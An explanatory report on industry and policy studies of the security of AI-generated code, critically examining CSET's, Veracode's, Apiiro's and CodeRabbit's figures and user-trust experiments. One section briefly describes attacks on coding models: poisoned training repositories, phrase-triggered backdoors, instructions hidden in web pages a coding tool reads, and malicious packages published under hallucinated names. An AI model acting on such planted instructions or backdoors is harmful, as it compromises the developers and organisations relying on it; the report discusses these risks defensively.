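# Industry and policy reports on the security of AI-generated code

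## What counts as insecure code, and what did Georgetown's 2024 report find?

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes, either from a request in ordinary language or by continuing code that a programmer has begun. Researchers began to test its security soon after GitHub released Copilot, an early coding assistant, in June 2021. Since 2024, a policy institute and several security companies have published figures, two of which circulate widely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University, reported in November 2024 that 48% of its code samples had a bug that a checking tool could detect. The security company Veracode reported in 2025 that 45% of its test tasks produced a known flaw. These figures come from different tests, and neither measures the share of AI-written code that an attacker could exploit.

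### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the tools that look for them

A weakness is a coding mistake that can lead to a security hole. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to cause harm in a particular running program. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* lists harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a web page looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types database commands instead of a name can read or change the data, an attack called SQL injection. Pasting in the input is a weakness wherever it occurs, and it becomes a vulnerability once the page is live and strangers can reach the input field. It may never become a vulnerability in a script that one analyst runs on her own laptop.

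MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a numbered catalogue of such mistakes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which SQL injection is CWE-89. It also ranks the 25 most dangerous entries each year. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) puts cross-site scripting first (a page passes an attacker's script on to other visitors' browsers) and SQL injection second. The OWASP Top 10, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, covers only web applications and groups weaknesses into broader classes of risk. Its top entry is broken access control, where users can reach data or functions they shouldn't have permission to use. The latest edition dates from November 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* (2025).

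Tests of AI-generated code involve hundreds or thousands of samples, so most rely on software to check them. Static analysis (SAST) software scans code for weaknesses without running it. Each finding it reports is one possible security problem, whether or not anyone can exploit it.

CSET used ESBMC, a model checker, which searches mathematically for any input that makes a program break a stated rule. ("Model" means a mathematical description of the program, not an AI model.) The survey *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), co-written by the tool's lead developer, describes the basic procedure. The tool unrolls the program to a fixed depth *k*, negates the safety rule, and passes the resulting formula to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they form a counterexample, a concrete case in which the program breaks the rule. If it finds none, the program doesn't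 break the rule up to depth *k*, but the check can still miss a bug that only appears deeper. A technique called *k*-induction can sometimes extend the result to executions of any length.

What produced the code also matters. CSET tested only raw models, meaning language models that answer one prompt with no tools, tests, scanner or reviewer around them. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs code and tests, and revises its work over many steps, so it may repair a flaw it wrote earlier or add a new one. Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain-language requests and accepting the code without reading it closely. The OWASP team added vibe coding to its 2025 edition as an awareness item, and team member Tanya Janca discussed the change in Stack Overflow's podcast *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026).

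### Where CSET's prompts came from

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) had Copilot complete 89 scenarios in which a naive answer could contain a known weakness. They found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, counting any program that contained a weakness from the CWE list, regardless of whether anyone could exploit it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25% in a 2023 replication.

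CSET's prompts derive from that Copilot study through *LLMSecEval*. For that paper, Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) took the three best-ranked working completions for each of 54 scenarios from the study, 162 programs in all. They had Codex, an early OpenAI code model, describe each program in English, then edited the descriptions by hand and kept 150 as prompts, 67 of them from C programs.

According to the Copilot study's labels, 85 of the 150 prompts describe code that contained a weakness. Tony and colleagues deleted every explicit mention of the flaws, but a description can include a flaw without naming it. One of their examples describes a web page that redirects visitors to a target address only if the address contains "example.com". An attacker can easily create a hostile address that contains that text, so a language model that follows the prompt exactly will write code with the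 weakness.

### What CSET tested

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) tested the early-2024 versions of five models on the 67 C prompts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three small open models with 7 billion parameters each: Code Llama 7B Instruct, WizardCoder 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct. C leaves memory management largely to the programmer, which makes it prone to errors that rarely arise in a language such as Python.

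One prompt is for a function that copies a given number of bytes from one memory location to another. It includes the assurance that the buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, is 256 bytes long, "so there is plenty of room to copy the message". This is misleading because the prompt doesn't limit the number of bytes to 256, and C does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer. Any extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory, which can crash the program or, in the worst case, let an attacker run their own code.

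Suppose a language model follows the prompt literally and writes the copy without a length check, in a program where the byte count comes from outside. ESBMC treats the count as an unknown and uses the solver to look for a value that causes a write beyond the buffer. A count of 257 does this, so the snippet fails verification. If the function refused any count above 256, it would pass this check. The failed snippet has a weakness, but whether that weakness is a vulnerability depends on the program someone later builds around it, particularly on whether an outsider can influence the count.

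The checker applied the same small set of rules to every snippet. It looked for:

- reads or writes outside an array, and illegal pointer dereferences (following a reference to memory that the program may not use);
- integer overflows, divisions by zero, undefined shift operations and floating-point results that are not numbers;
- memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and never releases it.

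Each snippet then received one of four results: verification succeeded, verification failed, error (the code did not compile or the tool could not check it), or unknown (the checker hit a limit of time or method). Ji and colleagues reran the prompts that had led to uncompilable code, which made little difference except for Mistral, whose error count fell from 22 to 12. Code Llama never produced usable code for five of the prompts, so its sample is 62 snippets instead of 67.

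### Results, and the choice of denominator

Across the five models, about 48% of the snippets compiled but failed verification, and about 30% compiled and passed. Ji and colleagues call the failed snippets "insecure" and the passed ones "secure". The remaining 22% or so received no verdict. Based on the error counts in CSET's appendix, about 14% of all snippets ended in an error, which leaves roughly 8% that the checker could not decide.

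Those missing verdicts change the headline considerably:

| Snippets in the denominator | Share that failed verification |
|---|---|
| All snippets | about 48% |
| Snippets that compiled and that the tool could check | about 56% |
| Snippets that received a pass or a fail | about 62% |

The last row is 48 / (48 + 30). The right figure depends on the reader's purpose. The 48% measures how often a request to one of these models yields code with a detectable bug. The lower rows are more useful to a reader who wants to know about code that might go into use, since code that does not compile cannot run or be attacked. Some of the snippets that failed to compile may also have been good code, because Mistral tended to write only the requested function instead of a complete program, and ESBMC rejected such fragments regardless of their quality.

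Every model produced buggy code for at least 40% of the prompts. WizardCoder had the most failures, and Code Llama had the lowest pass rate, at 19%. GPT-3.5-turbo did best, ahead of the more capable GPT-4. These results are weak evidence for ranking the models. With 67 snippets per model, the sampling error on a rate near one half is about 12 percentage points in either direction, and Ji and colleagues write that comparing models was not their purpose. They also write that GPT-4 produced more uncompilable snippets than GPT-3.5-turbo, but their appendix lists six errors for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-3.5-turbo.

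The kinds of bug varied less. All five models produced dereference failures, buffer overflows and memory leaks, which were the most common. Ji and colleagues class these as severe, because attackers have long used memory errors to take over C programs.

### How far the 48% reaches

Ji and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their test. Tony and colleagues designed the prompts to elicit weaknesses, so the prompts do not represent ordinary programming requests. Three of the five models were small even for open models in 2024, because CSET had to run them on its own virtual machines. Few companies would put all their code through a model checker, which is slow and expensive. For these reasons, Ji and colleagues describe the result as "a rough upper bound" on the insecure code that AI models produce with minimal intervention.

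The label "upper bound" is doubtful, though. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) ran the same checker, ESBMC, on 331,000 C programs from nine language models. The prompts were neutral, yet ESBMC flagged at least 62.07% of the programs. All of those programs compiled, so the fair comparison is with CSET's 56%. The comparison is imperfect because the programs averaged 86 lines, which leaves plenty of room for at least one bug, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Still, a high failure rate under ESBMC does not appear to require prompts designed to provoke mistakes.

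Part of the explanation is that the checker is strict. Tihanyi and colleagues had GPT-4 write a program that reads two numbers from the user and adds them. ESBMC reported three problems: two possible buffer overflows where the program reads its input, and an integer overflow in the addition, since a 32-bit integer cannot hold a sum above 2,147,483,647. The integer overflow is real, and a user who enters 2,147,483,647 and 1 gets a negative answer. This is harmless in a classroom exercise but could be serious in code that calculates how much memory to reserve, and the checker does not distinguish between the two cases. When asked for a version without security vulnerabilities, GPT-4 added a test for input that is not a number, but all three problems remained.

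In another respect, the 48% may be too low, because ESBMC's rules concern memory and arithmetic. The rules CSET applied include none of the top four weaknesses on MITRE's 2025 list: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery (tricking a logged-in user's browser into sending a command) and missing authorization. "Secure" in CSET's tables means free of a certain set of bugs, as far as the checker could tell, so a C program that passes every rule can still give confidential records to anyone who requests them.

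All five models have long been superseded, and the 48% figure measures only early-2024 systems. It is not evidence of how a late-2026 model would do on the same prompts, much less a coding agent that can compile its work, run a checker and try again. Assessing newer models requires newer tests, such as Veracode's, in which the average security pass rate was 56% in July 2026, according to *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

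### Attacks on models, and feedback into training

Ji and colleagues describe three kinds of risk but test only one, insecure output. They also consider attacks on the models themselves. An attacker can plant malicious code in the public repositories where developers collect training data, hoping that a model will learn to recommend it. An attacker can also build in a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase changes what the model writes, or hide instructions in a web page that a coding tool will later read. The more access a company gives such a tool to its internal systems, the more an attacker gains by controlling it.

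Attackers can also exploit a language model without having access to it, because models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Ji and colleagues cite tests by the security firm Vulcan Cyber, in which ChatGPT named at least one nonexistent package in its answers to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js and more than 80 of 227 about Python. Some of the invented names recur, so an attacker can publish malicious code under one of them and wait for people to install it.

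The remaining risk is downstream, where AI-generated code ends up in public repositories, developers train new models on it, and those models may learn its flaws. Ji and colleagues present this as a possibility and say nobody yet knows how today's output will affect later models. A 2023 study by Meta found that models with stronger coding skills were more likely to write insecure code. Ji and colleagues treat this only as a reason for more research, and their own result for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 is too small to support the finding.

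### Do people trust the code too much?

A bug in a model's output does no harm if the programmer catches it, so the risk depends heavily on how carefully people check. Ji and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They cite an industry survey in which 76% of 537 technology workers and managers said AI code is more secure than human code. But *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a survey by the security company Snyk in which 56.4% of software professionals called insecure AI suggestions common.

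The best-known experiment is by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of short security-related programming tasks and analysed five of them. A random 33 of the participants could consult an assistant built on Codex, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The share of answers that the researchers rated secure was lower with the assistant on four of the five tasks:

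| Task | With AI assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

On every task, participants with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones. This looks like automation bias, and the finding about confidence is probably the more important part of the study.

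The statistical evidence on security is weaker than the abstract's "significantly less secure" suggests. In a regression that controls for experience and security training, the assistant's effect over all tasks has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the effect is not significant on any single task after correction for multiple tests. Perry and colleagues report in their text a contrast on SQL injection of 36% with the assistant against 7% in the control group, but that 7% is a single participant. Their results table classes 21% of the control group's answers to that task as insecure, which would make the gap much smaller.

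Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, some with suggestions from a Codex model and some without. The assisted group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. The students themselves introduced 63% of the bugs in the assisted group's code, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The difference between groups in Perry's study came from the Python and JavaScript tasks, where safe code often depends on knowing which library to use. Neither experiment involved many professionals, and both used early Codex models.

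### The policy case

Ji and colleagues argue that users bear most of the burden of checking AI-generated code, and that they should not have to. They cite the White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which sought to move responsibility from individuals and small businesses to the organisations best placed to reduce risk at scale. For AI developers, this would mean removing known vulnerable code from training data and testing models for security as well as function. Popular rankings score models on whether their code works, using benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, so developers have little reason to give up performance for security. Ji and colleagues want rankings to include security scores, and want the makers of coding tools to build in security checks and suggest fixes.

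Ji and colleagues would apply the same security practices to all code, regardless of who or what wrote it, rather than create separate rules for AI code. Developers wrote insecure code long before language models did, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already publishes practices for catching it. Some organisations can follow those practices much more easily than others. A large company with established code review may catch most of what a model gets wrong. A small business may lack the staff, or may not realise that the output needs checking, so Ji and colleagues expect it to be more exposed. That is plausible, but they infer it from differences in resources; CSET did not measure flaws in companies of different sizes. Security professionals also disagree about how dangerous it is to ship such code unreviewed.

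Ji and colleagues also called on NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to extend "secure by design" principles to code-writing models. Under these principles, manufacturers should build security into a product instead of leaving customers to add it. CISA has continued to promote the approach for software in general. In its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the agency links MITRE's list to its Secure by Design initiative and, with MITRE, encourages organisations to use the list in their security strategies.

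## How did Veracode arrive at 45 percent, and where does the figure stand now?

For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), Veracode gave more than 100 language models the same 80 short coding tasks, each designed to test for a particular flaw. The resulting code contained that flaw in 45% of cases, so the security pass rate was 55%. Veracode has since published four more editions. In the latest, from 29 October 2026, the average pass rate is 62%, which puts the failure rate at 38%.

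### A function with a gap

Each task consists of one function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python. Veracode replaced some lines of the function with a comment describing what the missing code should do. The model received this code and an instruction to fill the gap, with no mention of security. There are at least two working ways to fill each gap, and at least one of them contains a known flaw. There are 80 tasks in total, five for each combination of four flaws and four languages.

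In one Python task, the function opens a database, and the comment asks for every column of the `users` table where the `id` matches the one supplied. The program gets that ID from whoever is at the keyboard. A model might fill the gap by joining pieces of text:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
```

Someone who types `7` gets the record of user 7. Someone who types `7 OR 1=1` gets the whole table, because the database treats the extra words as part of the command, and 1=1 is true for every row. The safe way is a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement:

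```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value, which the program sends separately from the command. The database now looks for a user whose ID is literally `7 OR 1=1` and finds none. Both lines return the same result for an ordinary ID, so both would pass a test that checks only whether the program works.

The other three flaws are:

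- **Weak cryptography (CWE-327):** the code uses an algorithm that attackers can break, such as the old DES cipher, where a safe one would do the job equally well.
- **Cross-site scripting (CWE-80):** the code puts a user's text, such as a blog comment, into a web page without neutralising the characters that a browser treats as instructions.
- **Log injection (CWE-117):** the code writes a user's text into a log file without removing line breaks. An attacker can submit a name, a line break and a fake log entry, and so mislead whoever later investigates.

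Veracode ran its own static analysis tool on the completed functions, except those that failed to compile. Veracode says it chose flaws that the tool detects very accurately, so it did not review the results by hand. The report gives no error rate. The tool traces data closely from one function to another, but it ignores the order of statements and the conditions under which each branch runs. It could therefore flag a function that rejects every dangerous input before using it.

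Veracode also did not test whether the code worked. A model could pass the SQL task by leaving out the query, though Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare.

The choice of flaws also limits what the result covers. Veracode wanted tasks with a clear safe option, so it left out path manipulation, where an attacker steers a program to the wrong file. A full fix for that flaw requires knowing which paths are legitimate in the application. Broken access control, the top entry in the OWASP list, is also missing.

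### Why two flaws are easy and two are hard

The average combines two very different sets of results:

| Flaw | Security pass rate, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% |
| SQL injection | 80% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% |
| Log injection | 12% |

For SQL injection and cryptography, the safe choice is always correct. A parameterised query does no harm even when the input is trustworthy, so a model can use one every time, regardless of what the rest of the program does.

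Whether code is vulnerable to cross-site scripting or log injection depends on where its data came from. A variable called `message` might hold fixed text that the programmer wrote or text that a user typed into a form elsewhere in the program, and a single function often doesn't show which. Veracode found that models cleaned such data only occasionally, often when a variable name such as "username" suggested user input. A human programmer who saw only that function would face the same problem.

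This explanation works better for log injection than for cross-site scripting. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that web pages usually have a safe default. A programmer can use the browser's `textContent` property, which displays text without interpreting it, instead of `innerHTML`. Modern frameworks neutralise text automatically. Vonk says log files have no equally standard safe function, so someone has to follow the data through the application.

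Pass rates also differed by language, averaging 62% for Python, 57% for JavaScript, 55% for C# and only 29% for Java. Veracode hypothesises that public Java code includes many old server programs, some written before programmers recognised SQL injection as a problem.

Since the flaws differ so much, the mix of tasks largely determines the headline. Models failed the SQL and cryptography tasks about 17% of the time and the scripting and logging tasks about 87% of the time. With those rates fixed, other mixes would have produced very different results:

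| Share of SQL and cryptography tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 75% | 35% |
| 50% (Veracode's design) | 52% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 0% | 87% |

Nobody has established how often each situation arises in ordinary programming, so no mix is the right one. Veracode's 45% is close to CSET's 48% only by coincidence, since CSET used a different language, tool and set of bug types. The table also shows that Veracode's own design should give a failure rate of 52%, not the 45% it reported. Later editions have a similar gap.

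### Five editions in fifteen months

| Edition | Newly tested models | Average pass rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | over 100 | 55% | not given |
| October 2025 | 20 listed | 57% (mean of the listed scores) | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | not given | 55% | not given |
| July 2026 | 11 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

In October 2025, 15 of the 20 listed models scored between 50% and 59%. The four that scored higher were all from OpenAI: GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 (70%), GPT-5 Nano (65%), and the open model gpt-oss-120b (65%). OpenAI's ten models averaged 61%, and the ten from other companies averaged 52%.

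Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put the average back at 55%. It described Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 as flat compared with earlier versions, and Google's Gemini 3 as slightly better than its predecessor. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published that July, put it at 56%, with more than half of the tested models between 50% and 53%.

Veracode first reported a meaningful gain in its October 2026 edition. According to Vonk, the pass rate for cross-site scripting rose from 15% in July to 18%, while log injection stayed near 12%, where it had been since the series began. The pass rates for SQL injection and cryptography barely changed from 83% and 87%. The weakest models still scored between 44% and 50%.

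The press release from Veracode (2026) describes the 73% as a record that broke a "previous high of 68%". But GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier, and Veracode had acknowledged in its July summary sheet, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), that the best score had fallen from 72%. The new record is one point above that score, and each of the test's 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points. With so few tasks, the sampling error on one model's score is about 10 points in either direction.

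The rise in the average from 56% to 62% has a similar weakness, since each edition tests different models and the rise partly reflects which ones Veracode included. Comparing models from one company is somewhat more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later, a gain too large to dismiss as noise.

### An average that does not match its parts

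If every flaw has the same number of tasks, the pass rates for the four flaws should average close to the overall pass rate. For July 2025 they average 48%, seven points below the reported 55%. The pass rates for the four languages average 51%. Vonk found a larger gap in October 2026. The 18 model scores do average 62%, but the pass rates average 50.4% by flaw and 52.9% by language.

Vonk suggests that Veracode may weight the categories differently or use unequal numbers of tasks. The SQL and cryptography tasks would have to make up two-thirds of the October test, instead of half, to produce 62%. Code that fails to compile could also change the mix of tasks in the results, because Veracode doesn't scan it. This may have mattered in 2025, when the results included older models that often wrote broken code, but it can't explain much in 2026, since 99.9% of the code compiled by July.

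Weighting the tasks differently also can't explain another set of figures from July 2026. Models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so any average of the two groups must lie between those figures, but the headline was 56%. The breakdowns and the headline therefore can't both summarise the same scores.

A plausible guess is that the headline figure averages only the models new to each edition, while the breakdowns pool every model tested so far. That would explain why the flaw rates change so little between editions, and a rough calculation supports it. Veracode had evaluated more than 150 models by spring 2026, and the July edition added 11. If the next 18 models raised the pooled average of the four flaws from 49.3% to 50.4%, those 18 must have averaged about 61%, close to the published 62%. The estimate could be off by a few points because Veracode rounded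 the July rates.

The guess has two weaknesses. Veracode describes the 56% as an average across more than 100 models, and pooling can't explain the gap in July 2025, when there were no earlier editions to pool.

If the guess is right, the 12% pass rate for log injection mostly reflects old models and is a poor guide to new ones. The best overall scores suggest this too. Under Veracode's 80-task design, a model that passed every SQL and cryptography task and nothing else would score 50%. GPT-5 Mini scored 72%, so it must have passed at least 44% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, assuming nearly all its code compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol must have passed at least 46% of them, if the October edition kept the same design. These models were far from reliable on those two flaws, but they did much better than the published averages.

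Chris Wysopal, Veracode's co-founder, is more cautious about the recent gain. Vonk reports his argument that better results on cross-site scripting don't yet prove that models can identify which inputs come from users and track where they go. A model could improve by routinely neutralising all text. That would still make the web page safer, but it would not show that the model could trace data through a large program.

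### Training data, reasoning and size

Veracode attributed the flat results of July 2025 to the code that models learn from. Public code almost always compiles, because programmers rarely save broken files, so better models learn to write code that compiles. But public code contains both safe and unsafe ways of doing the same job, and probably nobody labels which is which. Veracode argued that the security of the models' output has changed little because most models learn from essentially the same public code, which has also changed little.

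The argument is reasonable as an account of where models start, but it doesn't fit well with Veracode's own results. In the spring 2026 update, Veracode wrote that training data contains far more SQL queries built by joining text than parameterised ones, and that models generate whichever pattern is most common there. Yet models passed 82% of the SQL tasks in that edition. Either safe queries are more common in the training data than Veracode supposes, or models don't simply copy the most frequent pattern.

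The GPT-5 results are even harder to reconcile with the argument. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, scored 70% and 72%. GPT-5-chat, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released on the same day, scored 52%. The models may not share exactly the same training data, but a gap of about 20 points suggests that later training, or the reasoning itself, can matter a great deal. Veracode drew a similar conclusion and suggested that the reasoning steps might work like an internal code review. It also speculated that OpenAI had trained its models on security tasks, since the company publishes the models' results in hacking competitions.

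Reasoning alone does not ensure a higher score, however. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's reasoning model o4 Mini and the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 both scored 59%, and a higher reasoning setting did not change o4 Mini's score. By spring 2026, Veracode found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5, did no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. In July 2026, reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%, a much smaller gap than within the GPT-5 family. Reasoning models also tend to be newer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning.

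Model size made no visible difference at first. In July 2025, small models (under 20 billion parameters), medium models and large models (over 100 billion) all averaged about 51%. A year later, large models averaged 53% and the others 51%. In October 2026, according to Vonk, large models reached 55% and small ones stayed at 51%, which Veracode described as the first time larger models had scored higher. If these breakdowns pool old and new models, the newest large ones must be well above 55%. Size may not be the cause, though, because the largest recent models also differ from older ones in their training and their use of reasoning.

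### From test tasks to whole codebases

Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that when models had a choice between a secure and an insecure method, they chose the insecure one 45% of the time. The figure is a share of tasks that present this choice, not of all programming tasks or of lines of code.

By July 2026 Veracode was making a much broader claim. Its summary sheet states that AI writes roughly half of all committed code (code saved to a project's shared record), and that "the same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase". Some of the press accepted this. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reported that AI leaves a security hole in nearly half of the code it writes.

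Veracode's failure rate does not apply to all AI-generated code, because much ordinary code never touches a database, a web page, a log file or an encryption routine. Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 functions for a company, and 60 of them involve a choice like those in Veracode's test. At a failure rate of 44%, about 26 functions would contain one of the four flaws, or 2.6% of the total. The 60 is invented, and the real number would vary by project. Without that number, nobody can convert Veracode's result into a rate for a whole codebase.

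The "half" is doubtful as well. In its July post, Veracode limits the claim to organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, but the summary sheet omits this condition. Half of the code committed in a recent period is also less than half of a whole codebase, which may contain twenty years of earlier work.

The problem could also be larger than Veracode's result suggests. The test covers four flaws, and real programs can have many others, including the access-control mistakes that Veracode left out. A different test can also give a much worse result for the same model. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, funded by the security company Checkmarx. Kabanov tested four models, including GPT-5.5, on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only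 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and free of the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 therefore scored at most 36% on these tasks, compared with 68% in Veracode's test, though Veracode didn't require the code to work.

A more modest version of Veracode's argument holds. If models fail at a steady rate and companies use them to write more code of the same kind, the number of flaws that models produce will rise in proportion. Whether companies end up with more flaws overall depends on how often human programmers would have made the same mistakes, and Veracode did not test human programmers on its 80 tasks.

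## What do reports on real projects find, and is AI code worse than human code?

Studies of code committed to real projects mostly find more security problems where AI was involved. But the best-known ones count problems per month or per pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review), so they don't show whether AI code is riskier per line than human code. A Stanford study that compared them per line found that code written almost entirely by agents had nearly four times the human rate of security findings, while code that people and agents wrote together was close to the human rate.

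### Apiiro's tenfold increase

Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares developers at very large companies who use AI assistants with colleagues who do not. The AI users made three to four times as many commits but grouped them into fewer, larger pull requests. Apiiro, which sells application security software, scanned the code with its own analysis engine. It reports that by June 2025 AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024.

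That tenfold rise is a count, and a count can grow without the code getting any worse. In this invented example, three times as many developers use AI by June and each produces 3.3 times as much code:

| Invented example | December | June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using AI | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Lines per developer per month | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| Total lines | 1 million | 9.9 million |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | 1 | 1 |
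| Total findings | 1,000 | 9,900 |

Findings can rise almost tenfold while the risk per line of code stays the same. The security team would still have almost ten times as many findings to deal with, so the count matters for staffing. Apiiro's post doesn't give the number of AI users in each month or the amount of code they wrote, so the number of findings per line could have risen or fallen.

The title could also mislead readers into dividing ten by four and concluding that AI code carries 2.5 times the risk. The fourfold figure compares AI users with other developers, but the tenfold figure compares two months. Apiiro itself blurs this difference elsewhere in the post by writing that AI-assisted teams shipped ten times as many findings.

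The findings include exposed passwords and keys, cloud misconfigurations and problems in open-source dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025), dependencies were one of the two main causes of the surge. An assistant may have chosen a flawed package, but somebody else wrote it, so not all the findings are mistakes in AI-written lines.

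The two accounts describe the sample differently. Apiiro refers to several thousand developers and tens of thousands of repositories "across Fortune 50 enterprises". SiliconANGLE describes a single Fortune 20 company that used GitHub Copilot and had more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories. The data probably came from one company, since the sizes are compatible and a Fortune 20 company is also in the Fortune 50. But Apiiro writes "enterprises" in the plural and mentions a variety of coding assistants, which leaves some doubt. If it was one company, the curve may largely show how quickly that company rolled out Copilot.

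Apiiro's breakdown by type of flaw is harder to interpret because Apiiro doesn't make clear whether the figures are changes over time or differences between AI users and other developers. It reports 322% more privilege escalation paths, which let a user gain permissions they should not have, and 153% more architectural design flaws, but 76% fewer syntax errors and over 60% fewer logic bugs. If the 322% is an increase in the count over the same six months, privilege escalation paths grew about 4.2-fold while findings as a whole grew tenfold, so they became a smaller share of the total.

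The figure for leaked credentials has a similar problem. AI-assisted developers exposed certain keys to Microsoft's Azure cloud nearly twice as often as their colleagues. If that rate is per developer, and they made three to four times as many commits, they leaked fewer of these keys per commit. SiliconANGLE adds that developers without Copilot were more likely to expose generic API tokens, another kind of credential.

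### CodeRabbit's count per pull request

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares individual pull requests instead of monthly totals. CodeRabbit, which makes an AI code-review tool, analysed 470 pull requests from open-source GitHub projects and labelled 320 as co-authored by AI and 150 as human. The AI pull requests averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the human average of 6.45.

Those issues range from security flaws to confusing names and bad formatting. Security issues alone were about 1.5 times as common in AI code as in human code, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*. CodeRabbit's more widely quoted figure of "up to 2.74×" is the maximum for some type of security flaw, not the average. Help Net Security reports that improper password handling and insecure object references (where changing an ID in a request exposes someone else's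 data) were each just under twice as common in AI code.

CodeRabbit could not confirm who wrote each pull request. It looked for signs of an AI co-author and assumed that a person had written any pull request without them. Some developers who use AI leave no such signs, so the human group probably contains some AI code. If AI code does have more issues, this mislabeling would make the measured gap too small.

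The way CodeRabbit identified issues is a bigger concern. Help Net Security reports that automated tooling reviewed the pull requests and CodeRabbit sorted the results with its own taxonomy. The tool was presumably CodeRabbit's own reviewer, and neither account mentions people checking the results. The severity figures suggest that the tool labeled issues critical too readily. It reported 240 critical issues per 100 human pull requests and 341 per 100 AI ones, but an ordinary human change to an open-source project seems unlikely to contain more than two critical defects in the usual sense of "critical".

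CodeRabbit's summary also doesn't mention adjusting for pull request size. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer on average, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. Such a difference is quite possible, since Apiiro found that AI users submitted much larger pull requests. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, which draws on data from more than 400 organisations, also describes AI-authored code and pull request size growing together.

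*State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), from another code-review company, Kodus, reports a similar gap, with 1.6 times as many findings for AI-authored code as for human code. It also shows that a change in the sample can look like a change in behaviour. Across the Kodus platform, the median pull request grew from 73 to 157 lines between January 2025 and May 2026. But when Kodus followed the same 24 teams from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, size rose only 13%, with increases in 13 teams and decreases in 11. Most of the platform-wide increase came from new teams with different habits. Apiiro's totals could have risen in the same way if the teams that adopted AI later were working on riskier systems.

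### Did logic errors rise or fall?

CodeRabbit found logic and correctness issues 75% more common in AI pull requests, while Apiiro found that logic bugs had fallen by more than 60%. Both could be right if AI pull requests are much longer than human ones. For example, if AI code had 60% fewer logic errors per line but the average AI pull request were 4.4 times as long, it would contain about 75% more logic errors than a human one (0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76). The 4.4 is an invented figure, and CodeRabbit's summary doesn't show that its AI pull requests were that much longer.

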